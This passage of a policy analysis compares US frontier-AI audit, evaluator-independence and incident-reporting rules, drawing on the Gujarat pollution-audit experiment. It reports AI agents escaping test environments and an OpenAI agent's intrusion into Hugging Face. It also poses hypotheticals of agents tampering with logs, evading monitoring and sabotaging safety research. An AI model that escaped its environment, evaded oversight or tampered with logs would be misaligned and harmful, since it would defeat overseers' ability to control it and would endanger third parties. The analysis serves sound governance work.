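The bill counts property damage above $1 billion from a single incident as catastrophic. Yet in the last row, the most troubling case, a model worth $10 billion to society could be certain to cause a $2 billion disaster and still pass on a purely arithmetical reading. Few legislators can have intended that. The bill only requires assessors to take probability and magnitude "into consideration", so they could give disasters extra weight but don't have to.

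The standard in the third row creates an incentive problem. A company can meet it by making its model safer or by persuading the assessor that the model will be more useful, and optimistic forecasts cost much less than safeguards. The bill would let a company expose everyone else to more risk if it expects its model to achieve more in medicine or science.

Assessors would also have to decide whether to count all of a new model's benefits or only its improvement over the model it replaces. Counting only the improvement seems right, because if the new model is only slightly better, people would keep most of the benefits without it. That could cut the figure from $10 billion to $1 billion, and the tolerable probability from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The bill doesn't specify which to count, or distinguish between the people who receive the benefits and those who would suffer the harm.

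The standard also applies to each model separately. If ten models each carried an independent 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 10 per cent, even though every model had passed.

There is still a reasonable case for the standard. A company that releases a powerful model already makes this trade-off, usually without explaining it, and the bill would require an outsider to examine the reasoning. Medicines regulators also weigh benefits against risks, though they have clinical trials to work from. A rule that tolerated no catastrophic risk might prohibit every frontier model, including those that help defend against attacks.

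The standard would work better if it limited the probability of catastrophe however large the benefits. The Under Secretary could use the minimum requirements for assessments to specify how to count benefits, but a limit set that way would fit poorly with the statutory definition, and a court might strike it down. It would be safer for Congress to write the limit into the bill.

The bill gives assessors some reason to be careful. An assessor can lose its licence if models it verified fail to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and the company ignored its advice. But one disaster wouldn't prove that an assessor was wrong to estimate the risk at 1 per cent. Licensed assessors would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, unless a victim could prove by clear and convincing evidence that an assessor's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection,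 a small non-profit would be foolish to assess a model that could cause a trillion dollars of damage. But this immunity is very broad, and it leaves the loss of a licence as the main sanction.

### A ceiling or a floor for the states

Section 9 of the July text would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. A state therefore couldn't require a stricter audit than the federal one.

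Illinois could argue that its audit duty isn't "new", and so falls outside the clause, if it was already law when Congress acted. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 315 among the clause's targets, which counts against that argument, but a court would start with the text.

California's two September laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, would probably survive because the clause protects developers from state obligations. AB 1405 regulates auditors, and SB 813 doesn't require developers to do anything. States could also still set rules for the AI their own governments buy, so Illinois might be able to demand an audit from any company that wanted to sell to its agencies, even if it could no longer demand one from everybody.

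Trahan's reported rewrite would change the federal rules from a maximum to a minimum standard by overriding only less stringent state laws. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that it would also require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors with few people involved, and to have it audited.

A federal floor would let Illinois keep its audit if that audit was at least as strict as the federal one. Lawyers could argue at length about which is stricter, because Illinois's audit covers more duties, while the federal auditor would have better access to staff and systems.

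The difference between compliance and adequacy would matter especially in audits of recursive self-improvement. A compliance auditor could use company records to establish how much of the code for a new model came from AI and whether people reviewed it as the framework promised. Whether that review would catch sabotage by a capable model is a question of adequacy. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others lists both recursive self-improvement and stronger assessment capacity among the issues California still has to address after SB 53.

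### The rules compared

The table includes the government testing schemes described earlier, because they are model evaluations even though no private auditor is involved.

| Rule | Status on 4 December 2026 | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment | Model evaluation by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act | In force; signed | Not required | Not required | Companies disclose any involvement |
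| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits from 2028 | Annual | Not required | Companies disclose any involvement |
| California SB 813 | Signed; effective 1 January 2027 | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | By the company itself | By the company itself | Required of signatories, with two exceptions |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | In force | At the Commission's discretion | No separate duty | At the Commission's discretion |
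| White House Accord | Voluntary | Closest match | No clear commitment | No clear commitment |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending | Annual, for large and very large developers | At least every six months, for very large developers | Possible as part of an assessment |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Pending | Not required | Not required | By the Department of Energy |
| American AI Security Act | Pending | Not required | NSA recommendations before release | By the NSA |
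| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | None | None | Government tests of hacking ability |

### Cost, secrecy and immature methods

Audit costs under the FRONTIER Act would add up, because a very large developer would need one compliance audit and at least two adequacy assessments a year, plus any that the Under Secretary ordered. There is little evidence yet on what such work costs, but *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that the research organisation METR used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI supplied the credits free of charge, which raises a question about METR's independence.

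For a company just above Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold, $400,000 is 0.08 per cent of annual revenue. A full audit would also involve salaries and the time of the company's own engineers, so the real cost could be several times higher and still be modest for a company of that size. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate that running an earlier version of the auditor registry would cost the public $5 million to $10 million a year.

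Companies have a fairer complaint about duplication than about the overall cost, because they might have to prove the same thing to several governments. Illinois would accept an equivalent federal regime, and SB 813 directs California's agency to let companies reuse audits that meet its requirements, where practicable. These provisions should reduce duplication if officials are willing to recognise each other's work.

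Companies also worry about secrecy, because an auditor's notes might contain training methods worth billions or a list of weaknesses that would help someone steal a model. Illinois lets companies control how auditors handle documents, and the FRONTIER Act would let them impose similar restrictions on compliance auditors. For adequacy assessors, any restrictions must be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and the assessor must describe in its report any material limit on what it could see. That disclosure rule is a good compromise because a company can protect a secret while readers still learn that the assessor didn't see everything. Illinois's law has no equivalent rule, though it does require a description of the information reviewed.

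The strongest objection concerns audit methods. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued during the Illinois debate that no credible independent audit ecosystem yet existed, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Auditors have such standards for examining records and controls, but they have no comparable agreement on how to judge whether a frontier model is safe.

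This argument is much stronger against adequacy assessments than against compliance audits. Checking whether a company ran the tests it promised, on the dates it promised, is ordinary audit work with some technical help. Illinois chose this kind of check, which auditors can already do reasonably well. But a company with a poor framework can receive a clean report, which customers and politicians may mistake for a certificate of safety.

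Supporters of mandatory audits reply that methods won't mature until audits are required, because few firms will train specialists for a service that no customer has to buy. This is plausible, and is a reason to start with the simpler check. The rules differ in who bears the consequences if auditors remain scarce. In Illinois, a company that can't find a competent auditor breaks the law, while the EU Code lets a company proceed without an evaluator if it can't find one. The FRONTIER Act would postpone adequacy assessments until a qualified organisation existed. It would also require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to report every year on how many qualified organisations there were and whether they could meet demand.

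## Can auditors be independent of the companies they check?

Auditors cannot be fully independent of AI developers while the developers choose them, pay them and control what they see. Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act ban the cruder conflicts of interest, such as owning shares in a client, but both let developers choose their auditors. The best experimental evidence comes from pollution audits in India, and it suggests that auditors are much less independent when the companies they check hire and pay them.

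An auditor who criticises a frontier developer may lose the client and struggle to find another, because only a handful of companies train these models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between the companies and their evaluators. Few outsiders have the skills for the work, and many of those who do used to work for the developers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) argues that testing a model takes scarce specialists, but ordinary IT and security auditors can check much of what surrounds it, such as access controls and logs.

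### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years running, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost a typical textile plant's auditor about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

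Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, a randomly chosen half of them followed new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
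- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeats.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old rules. Auditors there had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. The auditors reported 7 per cent of factories over the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found 59 per cent. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

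The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better people.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their pollution. This result is less secure than the one about honesty, because capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings nearly halves the effect, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose.

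Duflo and her colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but they began at the same time for every factory under the new rules. The researchers also warn that the findings may not apply to other industries.

### What carries over to AI

AI auditors also have an incentive to please their clients, and it is probably stronger than it was for factory auditors in Gujarat. An audit team there could take up to 15 factories a year, so at full capacity it would lose less than 7 per cent of its work if one client left, while an AI auditor with two clients would lose half. But AI auditors also have more reputation to lose than auditors of a textile mill, because journalists and rival researchers read reports on frontier models closely.

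Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. A government could charge developers a levy and pay auditors from it. The FRONTIER Act would collect fees from large developers, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

Random assignment makes less sense with a handful of clients. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year. If five developers shared three qualified assessors, a draw could easily match a company with an assessor that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right expertise. Taking the choice away from the company matters more than making it random, so a regulator could assign assessors deliberately and rotate them every few years.

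Re-checking is the hardest part to transfer to AI. Two laboratories that measure emissions from the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar results. A second AI assessor could likewise repeat a specified test, or confirm that engineers reviewed a log when they claimed to. But two competent assessors might honestly disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate, and paying them to agree would encourage each to guess what the other would write. Paying for accuracy would therefore work better for compliance audits than for assessments of adequacy.

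### Conflict-of-interest rules in the bills

The FRONTIER Act would forbid a developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer could pay for the audit, but the payment could not depend on the result. Illinois has similar bans. Neither set of rules stops a developer from replacing an auditor after an unfavourable report, so an auditor can still expect to earn more in future by being lenient.

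The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives leaves most of the detail about adequacy assessors to the Under Secretary for AI Security. Those regulations would have to require assessors to report their funding sources and revenue, and to check their own staff and leaders for ties to the AI industry. Applicants for a licence would have to demonstrate their independence from the industry. The lead assessor would certify in each report that the organisation had no conflicts of interest, and subcontractors would have to follow the same conflict rules.

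The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an assessor's licence on finding that it had lost its independence, strayed seriously from its approved methods, or verified models that turned out not to meet the bill's safety standard. In the last case, the assessor could keep its licence by showing that:

1. it had identified the weakness in a report and recommended corrections that would have been adequate
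2. the failure happened because the developer didn't make those corrections, and not because of a flaw in the assessor's own work

Suppose an assessor warns that a company's monitoring would miss an agent tampering with the logs, and recommends a fix that would work. The company ignores the advice, and an agent tampers with the logs and escapes. The assessor keeps its licence. If it had recommended a fix that wouldn't have worked, it could have lost the licence despite the warning.

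This exception rewards assessors for candour, but it also gives them a reason to list every weakness they can imagine. The bill limits that tactic by requiring them to sign an opinion on whether the company's response is adequate as well.

Gujarat's experience suggests that the threat of revocation won't achieve much unless somebody checks the assessors' work. The state could already strike off dishonest auditors, but it had no routine way of finding out which reports were false. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. However, the bill doesn't require regular checks or say that a different organisation must do them. A regulator might also hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three organisations held one.

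The Government Accountability Office would warn Congress each year if the market for assessors was failing. It would have to count the assessors, evaluate how independent they were, identify threats to their independence and recommend changes to the law.

The table compares these arrangements with the Gujarat experiment and with Anthropic's voluntary agreement with METR, described below.

| | Gujarat's new rules | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic and METR |
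|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | Researchers, at random | The company | The company; from a licensed list for adequacy assessments | The company |
| Who pays? | A central fund | The company | The company | METR's donors |
| Does anyone repeat the work? | Yes, for 20 per cent of readings | Not required | If the Under Secretary orders it | No known requirement |

### How independent is METR?

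METR is a non-profit that tests frontier models and investigates incidents. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR raised $71 million in six months. The article also reports that its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR lists charitable foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute among its funders, and gets a small part of its income from a contract to help the European AI Office assess loss-of-control risks. It takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a lot of free computing on their models.

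METR appears to have tightened its rules on donations. Its chief executive, posting as elizabethbarnes on the Effective Altruism Forum, once acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and was open to donations from some AI company employees. METR's *Why donate?* page now rules out donations that frontier company employees make or direct.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has argued that private auditors such as METR are prone to conflicts of interest, and questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. The writer Kevin Bass claims that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps fund philanthropies that support METR. Protos reported this claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* without verifying it. Moskovitz says that the shares are entirely in his foundation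 and bring him no personal benefit.

Even if Bass is right about the money, an indirect link through a donor creates a weaker incentive than a fee from the company. Shared careers and friendships may matter more, and they are harder to regulate. The FRONTIER Act would make assessors report their funding to the regulator, but it wouldn't require anyone to publish those reports.

METR's published work provides some evidence of its independence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from automating AI research and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. For instance, Anthropic relied on a staff survey that METR found provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access five months later, though a finding that delayed a valuable product would be a tougher test.

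### The pledges to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies have since signed agreements, but only Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to Amodei's proposal.

Under that agreement, announced in October, six METR staff work with Anthropic. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that METR can publish its analysis of risks, incidents and practices, and that Anthropic can request redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. METR may describe the redactions publicly, according to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system.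 Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident examiners in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs rejects the comparison. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that big banks get whole teams with rotating staff. Bank examiners also work for public authorities, and banks can't refuse them.

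Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is much less independent. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, some evaluators have called for embedded evaluators to have no other major commercial dealings with the companies they assess. It's unclear whether the FRONTIER Act's ban on mutual financial interests would rule out a partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic, because the bill doesn't define a financial interest.

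On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for short pilots on agreed subjects. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

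In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. None of the agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is what a compliance audit would check. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it looks more like consulting than outside oversight.

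Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them have said they believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more cautious about what they share.

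### Government testers or private verifiers?

Representative Josh Gottheimer argues for compulsory government testing partly because government testers can hold security clearances. This is an advantage when testers need classified information to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. He accepts that outside organisations can also help developers assess their models, MeriTalk reports.

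Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues for a network of private verifiers in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He says no single licensing body could understand every risk from such a general technology, and that the AI industry and its opponents would both put political pressure on it. He would still fund government testing for national-security risks, so he and Gottheimer disagree more about whether the government should be able to hold models back than about who should test them.

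Public testers have conflicts of interest too. A government that wants its country's AI companies to grow may not welcome bad news about them. Gujarat's high court introduced private audits because state inspections seemed to be failing. But private competition didn't solve the problem either, because factories could shop around for a cheap and lenient auditor. Competition among AI verifiers would have the same weakness if they mainly tried to please developers.

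Asma Shora, a visiting fellow at Cambridge, argues in the Hindustan Times that embedded evaluation shouldn't remain a private arrangement between large companies and non-profits, even if changing it requires significant public investment. One option is to keep the FRONTIER Act's private assessors but have the Under Secretary assign them and pay them from a levy on developers. This would probably need an amendment, because the bill requires each company to retain its own assessor. It would also let the Under Secretary, a political appointee, pick a friendly or hostile assessor, so the law should require a random draw whenever more than one qualified organisation is available.

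## What must be reported, to whom and how soon?

California is the only US state where frontier developers already have to report safety incidents to the government. They must tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident, but most kinds count only if someone died or was injured. New York's reporting requirement takes effect on 1 January 2027 with a 72-hour deadline, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice have between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. Two pending federal bills would require companies to report some incidents that hurt nobody.

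One of these is the FRONTIER Act, and the other is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced by Representative Nathaniel Moran, who also co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. The Commerce Department would use capability or other thresholds to decide which models Moran's bill covers. In the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, Moran argues that the government has no formal way to learn when something goes wrong with these systems.

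| | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status on 4 December 2026 | In force | Voluntary | Pending | Pending |
| Trigger | Loss of control or tampering with weights that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | Loss of control; unauthorised access to weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Attempts to evade oversight; theft of weights; dangerous capabilities; some near misses |
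| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under Secretary for AI Security; for imminent danger, law enforcement | Secretary of Commerce |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity breaches; 10 for deaths; 15 for other serious harm | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours from discovery of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief; faster for an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm |
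| Contents | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, any link to internal use | Harm, chain of events, model involved, causes, company's response | Date, why the incident qualifies, any link to internal use, anything the regulator adds | Description, date of discovery, suspected causes, failed safeguards, security implications |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | AI Act confidentiality rules apply | Only officials who need the report can see it; state attorneys general can opt in | Exempt from public-records requests; limits on using reports against the developer |
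| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | None under the Code; the AI Act has its own reporting duty and fines | $1 million per violation per day | $2 million per violation per day |

New York and Illinois use California's triggers. New York's reports will go to a new AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's emergency management agency will oversee reporting there, also from January.

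California's 24-hour rule applies only to a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, although the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) at one point describes it as applying to incidents that involve either. A loss of control isn't a critical safety incident until it has hurt someone. Suppose a company realises that an escaped agent is about to shut down a hospital's ventilators. If nobody has been hurt yet, and the agent hasn't deceived its developer, the rule doesn't require the company to warn anyone. Most companies surely would, but the gap is strange for an emergency rule.

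The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act closes this gap by counting loss of control even without any injury. But its 72-hour duty applies "except as provided" in the 24-hour clause, which mentions only law enforcement. A company could therefore argue that it need not tell the Under Secretary at all in the most urgent cases.

### When the clock starts

A reporting deadline can run from the incident itself, from its discovery, or from when a company has good reason to believe it happened. None of the four texts in the table uses the date of the incident, which would be harsh on a company that couldn't have known. SB 53 uses discovery but doesn't define it, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* advises companies' lawyers to work out their own definition of "discover". The federal bills mostly use reasonable belief, and the EU Code's deadlines run from when the company becomes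 aware that its model was involved.

The difference can be several weeks. Suppose an agent escapes on 1 March and injures someone. On 10 March an engineer notices strange traffic in the logs, and on 25 March investigators confirm what happened. If "discover" means "confirm", the company has until 9 April, 39 days after the escape, to tell California. If the logs were enough for a reasonable belief on 10 March, the deadline would be 13 March under the FRONTIER Act and 17 March under Moran's bill.

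A discovery rule gives companies a reason to investigate slowly, or at least to delay a conclusion. Reasonable belief is a better starting point because it doesn't depend on the company's final conclusion. But both federal bills still depend on what the company actually learns, so the reporting deadline might never start running for a developer that hardly looks at its logs. SB 53 addresses this indirectly, because a large developer that skips monitoring promised in its framework breaks the law even if it never discovers anything.

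The victim of an incident sometimes learns of it before the developer does. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion before it knew who was responsible, and five days later OpenAI announced that its own agent had done it (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act let members of the public report incidents, which might help in such a case. But officials have to review developers' reports and don't have to review anyone else's.

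### How little a report can contain

A company can meet SB 53's incident-reporting requirement in about three sentences. For example, it could report that a model it was using internally escaped on 1 March, that the model's actions injured a contractor, and that the event therefore qualifies as a reportable incident. The law doesn't require the company to name the model, explain the cause, describe any fix, or state whether the model is back under control. The company may amend the report when it learns more, but it doesn't have to, and the law's section on incident reports doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services power to demand further details.

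A short form makes sense when a company has only a few hours to fill it in, but California uses one with a 15-day deadline, by which time a competent company should know much more. Moran's bill requires companies to report suspected causes and failed safeguards within a week, as far as they know them, and to file supplementary reports as more facts emerge. The EU Code goes further, requiring signatories to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

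The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others concludes that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and decide how to triage it. The state could do some of this without new legislation by adding optional questions to its form.

The public will learn even less than the state does. People can't obtain incident reports through records requests, and even the copies that legislators receive may have trade secrets redacted, according to CalMatters (2025). From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised and aggregated yearly summary. Keeping companies anonymous will be hard with so few developers, because a single distinctive detail could identify one.

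California has not yet published an official count of the reports it has received since January 2026. The May version of the Cal OES portal page explained how to file a report but gave no figures. The first annual summary should include some, but a low number would be hard to interpret because it could mean either that models had caused few injuries or that companies had failed to notice or report them.

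California might eventually stop receiving some reports. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting rule that is roughly as strict as the state's, or stricter, and companies can then follow that rule instead, even if it doesn't require them to report to California.

### The near-miss problem

The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) describe timely reporting as essential for telling authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks". A rule that requires a report only after someone is injured works against that aim. By the time an escaped agent hurts someone, the same weakness may have let several others escape without causing harm, and reports of those escapes could have given people a chance to fix it before anyone was hurt.

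Even the law's supporters now accept this criticism. SB 53 didn't cover the OpenAI hack, which its author, Scott Wiener, has called a mistake (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). In September, Newsom told state agencies to recommend how the law could cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, include wider incident reporting and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The Legislature hasn't yet enacted any of them.

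The usual worry about a wider trigger is that the regulator would receive more reports than it could handle. How serious this is depends on which events must be reported. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California's announcement of the recommendations, refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A small office could read dozens of reports. Including failed attempts could produce far more, because developers run automated tests in bulk, and one badly designed test could produce the same violation thousands of times.

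Moran's bill has this difficulty. It covers behaviour suggesting that a model is "attempting" to evade oversight, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access, whether or not it succeeds. Behaviour in a test is exempt only if the test alone elicited it, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do once deployed. A company will seldom be certain of the last condition, so a cautious one would report a great deal.

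A separate clause covers near misses in the ordinary sense. A company would have to report when one of the bill's listed incidents or harms was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and was avoided only through luck or someone else's actions. For example, it would have to report a thief who nearly copied a model's weights but lost his internet connection. If the company's own security had stopped him, this clause wouldn't apply, although the bill's clause on attempted theft might. The near-miss clause is a sensible way to find unfixed weaknesses, but the regulator will hear less about safeguards that barely worked.

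Concealment is a harder problem than the volume of reports. A company that must report every escape has less reason to look for escapes or to record clearly what it finds. Moran proposes limiting how the reports can be used. Courts and agencies couldn't use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and governments couldn't use its contents to regulate that company or take enforcement action. The proposal makes exceptions for preventing a risk to public safety and for enforcing the reporting duty itself. Anyone could still bring a case using evidence obtained independently.

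This protection should make reports more candid, but it would also stop an injured person from using what may be the clearest account of what went wrong. Officials might also end up in court over whether an order to fix a safeguard "prevents a risk", which the bill allows, or "regulates" the company, which it doesn't allow.

A better compromise might be for companies to report each case within days when a model leaves its permitted environment or reaches somebody else's systems, and to send a periodic log of failed attempts. The EU Code does a little of this, because a report on a serious incident must include related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses. But a near miss unconnected to a serious incident doesn't have to be reported.

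### What aviation does differently

American aviation separates collecting reports of near misses from investigating accidents. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report mistakes and close calls. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can fine people and suspend licences, generally doesn't use the reports for enforcement, except for accidents or crimes. NASA has no power over pilots' careers, so pilots have little to fear from reporting to it honestly.

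The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. It can subpoena evidence, and it publishes its findings and recommendations, but it can't make rules or impose fines. So people report small failures voluntarily and confidentially, while large ones go to the board, which doesn't depend on voluntary cooperation.

This division of labour would be easier to copy for AI than the anonymity. Thousands of similar flights take place each day, so a report about a missed altitude could come from almost any crew, but a report about an agent that escaped a particular kind of hacking test might fit only one company. Another difference is that individuals send NASA the reports, whereas nearly all the AI rules rely on a company to report itself.

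The precedent from cybersecurity is less encouraging. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, with members from government and industry, under an executive order from President Biden. Its best-known report, in 2024, criticised Microsoft's security culture after hackers linked to China had broken into officials' email accounts. The board had no subpoena power, so it relied on companies to cooperate. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. Congress had never established the board by statute, so it was easy to dissolve.

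### The ROOT CAUSE Act and its rival

Representatives Morgan Luttrell (Republican) and Ritchie Torres (Democrat) introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the bill would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. The board would establish the causes of major cyber incidents and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. It would have no regulatory or enforcement powers, and its reviews wouldn't assign civil or criminal liability. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases.

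The lack of enforcement powers isn't necessarily a weakness, since the aviation board has none either. Access to evidence matters more. The bill includes rules on access to information, but neither press account mentions subpoena power. If the board had to rely on voluntary cooperation, it would share its predecessor's main limitation. It would at least be harder to abolish, because Congress would have created it.

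It also covers only some loss-of-control incidents. An agent breaking into a hospital's network would clearly count as a cyber incident, but a model quietly sabotaging its developer's safety research might not, even though investigators could learn far more from it.

Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, introduced in September, is closer to the aviation model. It would create a five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with subpoena power and a duty to publish its findings. It would also set up a voluntary, anonymised system for individuals and organisations to report near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. AI companies now largely investigate their own models' break-ins and decide what to report, which critics regard as a conflict of interest. Markey wants to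 solve this problem, as SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* explains.

Markey's board would both collect voluntary reports and investigate incidents, two functions that aviation keeps separate. A company might hesitate to volunteer an embarrassing near miss to a board that could later subpoena its records. Giving the reporting system to a different agency would be a simple fix. Senator Mark Warner's July bill also includes a voluntary reporting system for AI safety incidents.

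### Whistleblowers as a second channel

A reporting duty fails if the company hides the incident or persuades itself that nothing reportable happened. Its employees may disagree, and SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against some of them, called "covered employees", for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The employee doesn't need to show that anyone has been hurt, so a member of a safety team could tell the attorney general about a near miss that the company had no duty to report.

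Covered employees can sue over retaliation. According to the Mondaq guide, once an employee shows a violation on the balance of probabilities, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its conduct. The law also requires companies to tell these employees about their rights and provides for an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The final law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed an agent tampering with its logs probably wouldn't qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects a much wider group of workers, but mainly when they report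 a breach of the law, and an AI's escape may not be one if it causes no harm.

The EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, covers more people, including contractors and former workers. But it too mainly protects reports of legal breaches, so someone who reported a near miss that broke no rule would have a weaker claim to protection.

SB 53 also limits its protection to employees who report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. Telling an outside evaluator isn't protected, so the two former OpenAI employees who link their dismissal to their contact with evaluators would struggle to rely on this part of the law. The law also wouldn't protect a METR evaluator who took a concern to the state, because METR's staff don't work for the developer. Their freedom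 to speak depends on the contract METR signed.

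## What do Britain, China and international agreements require?

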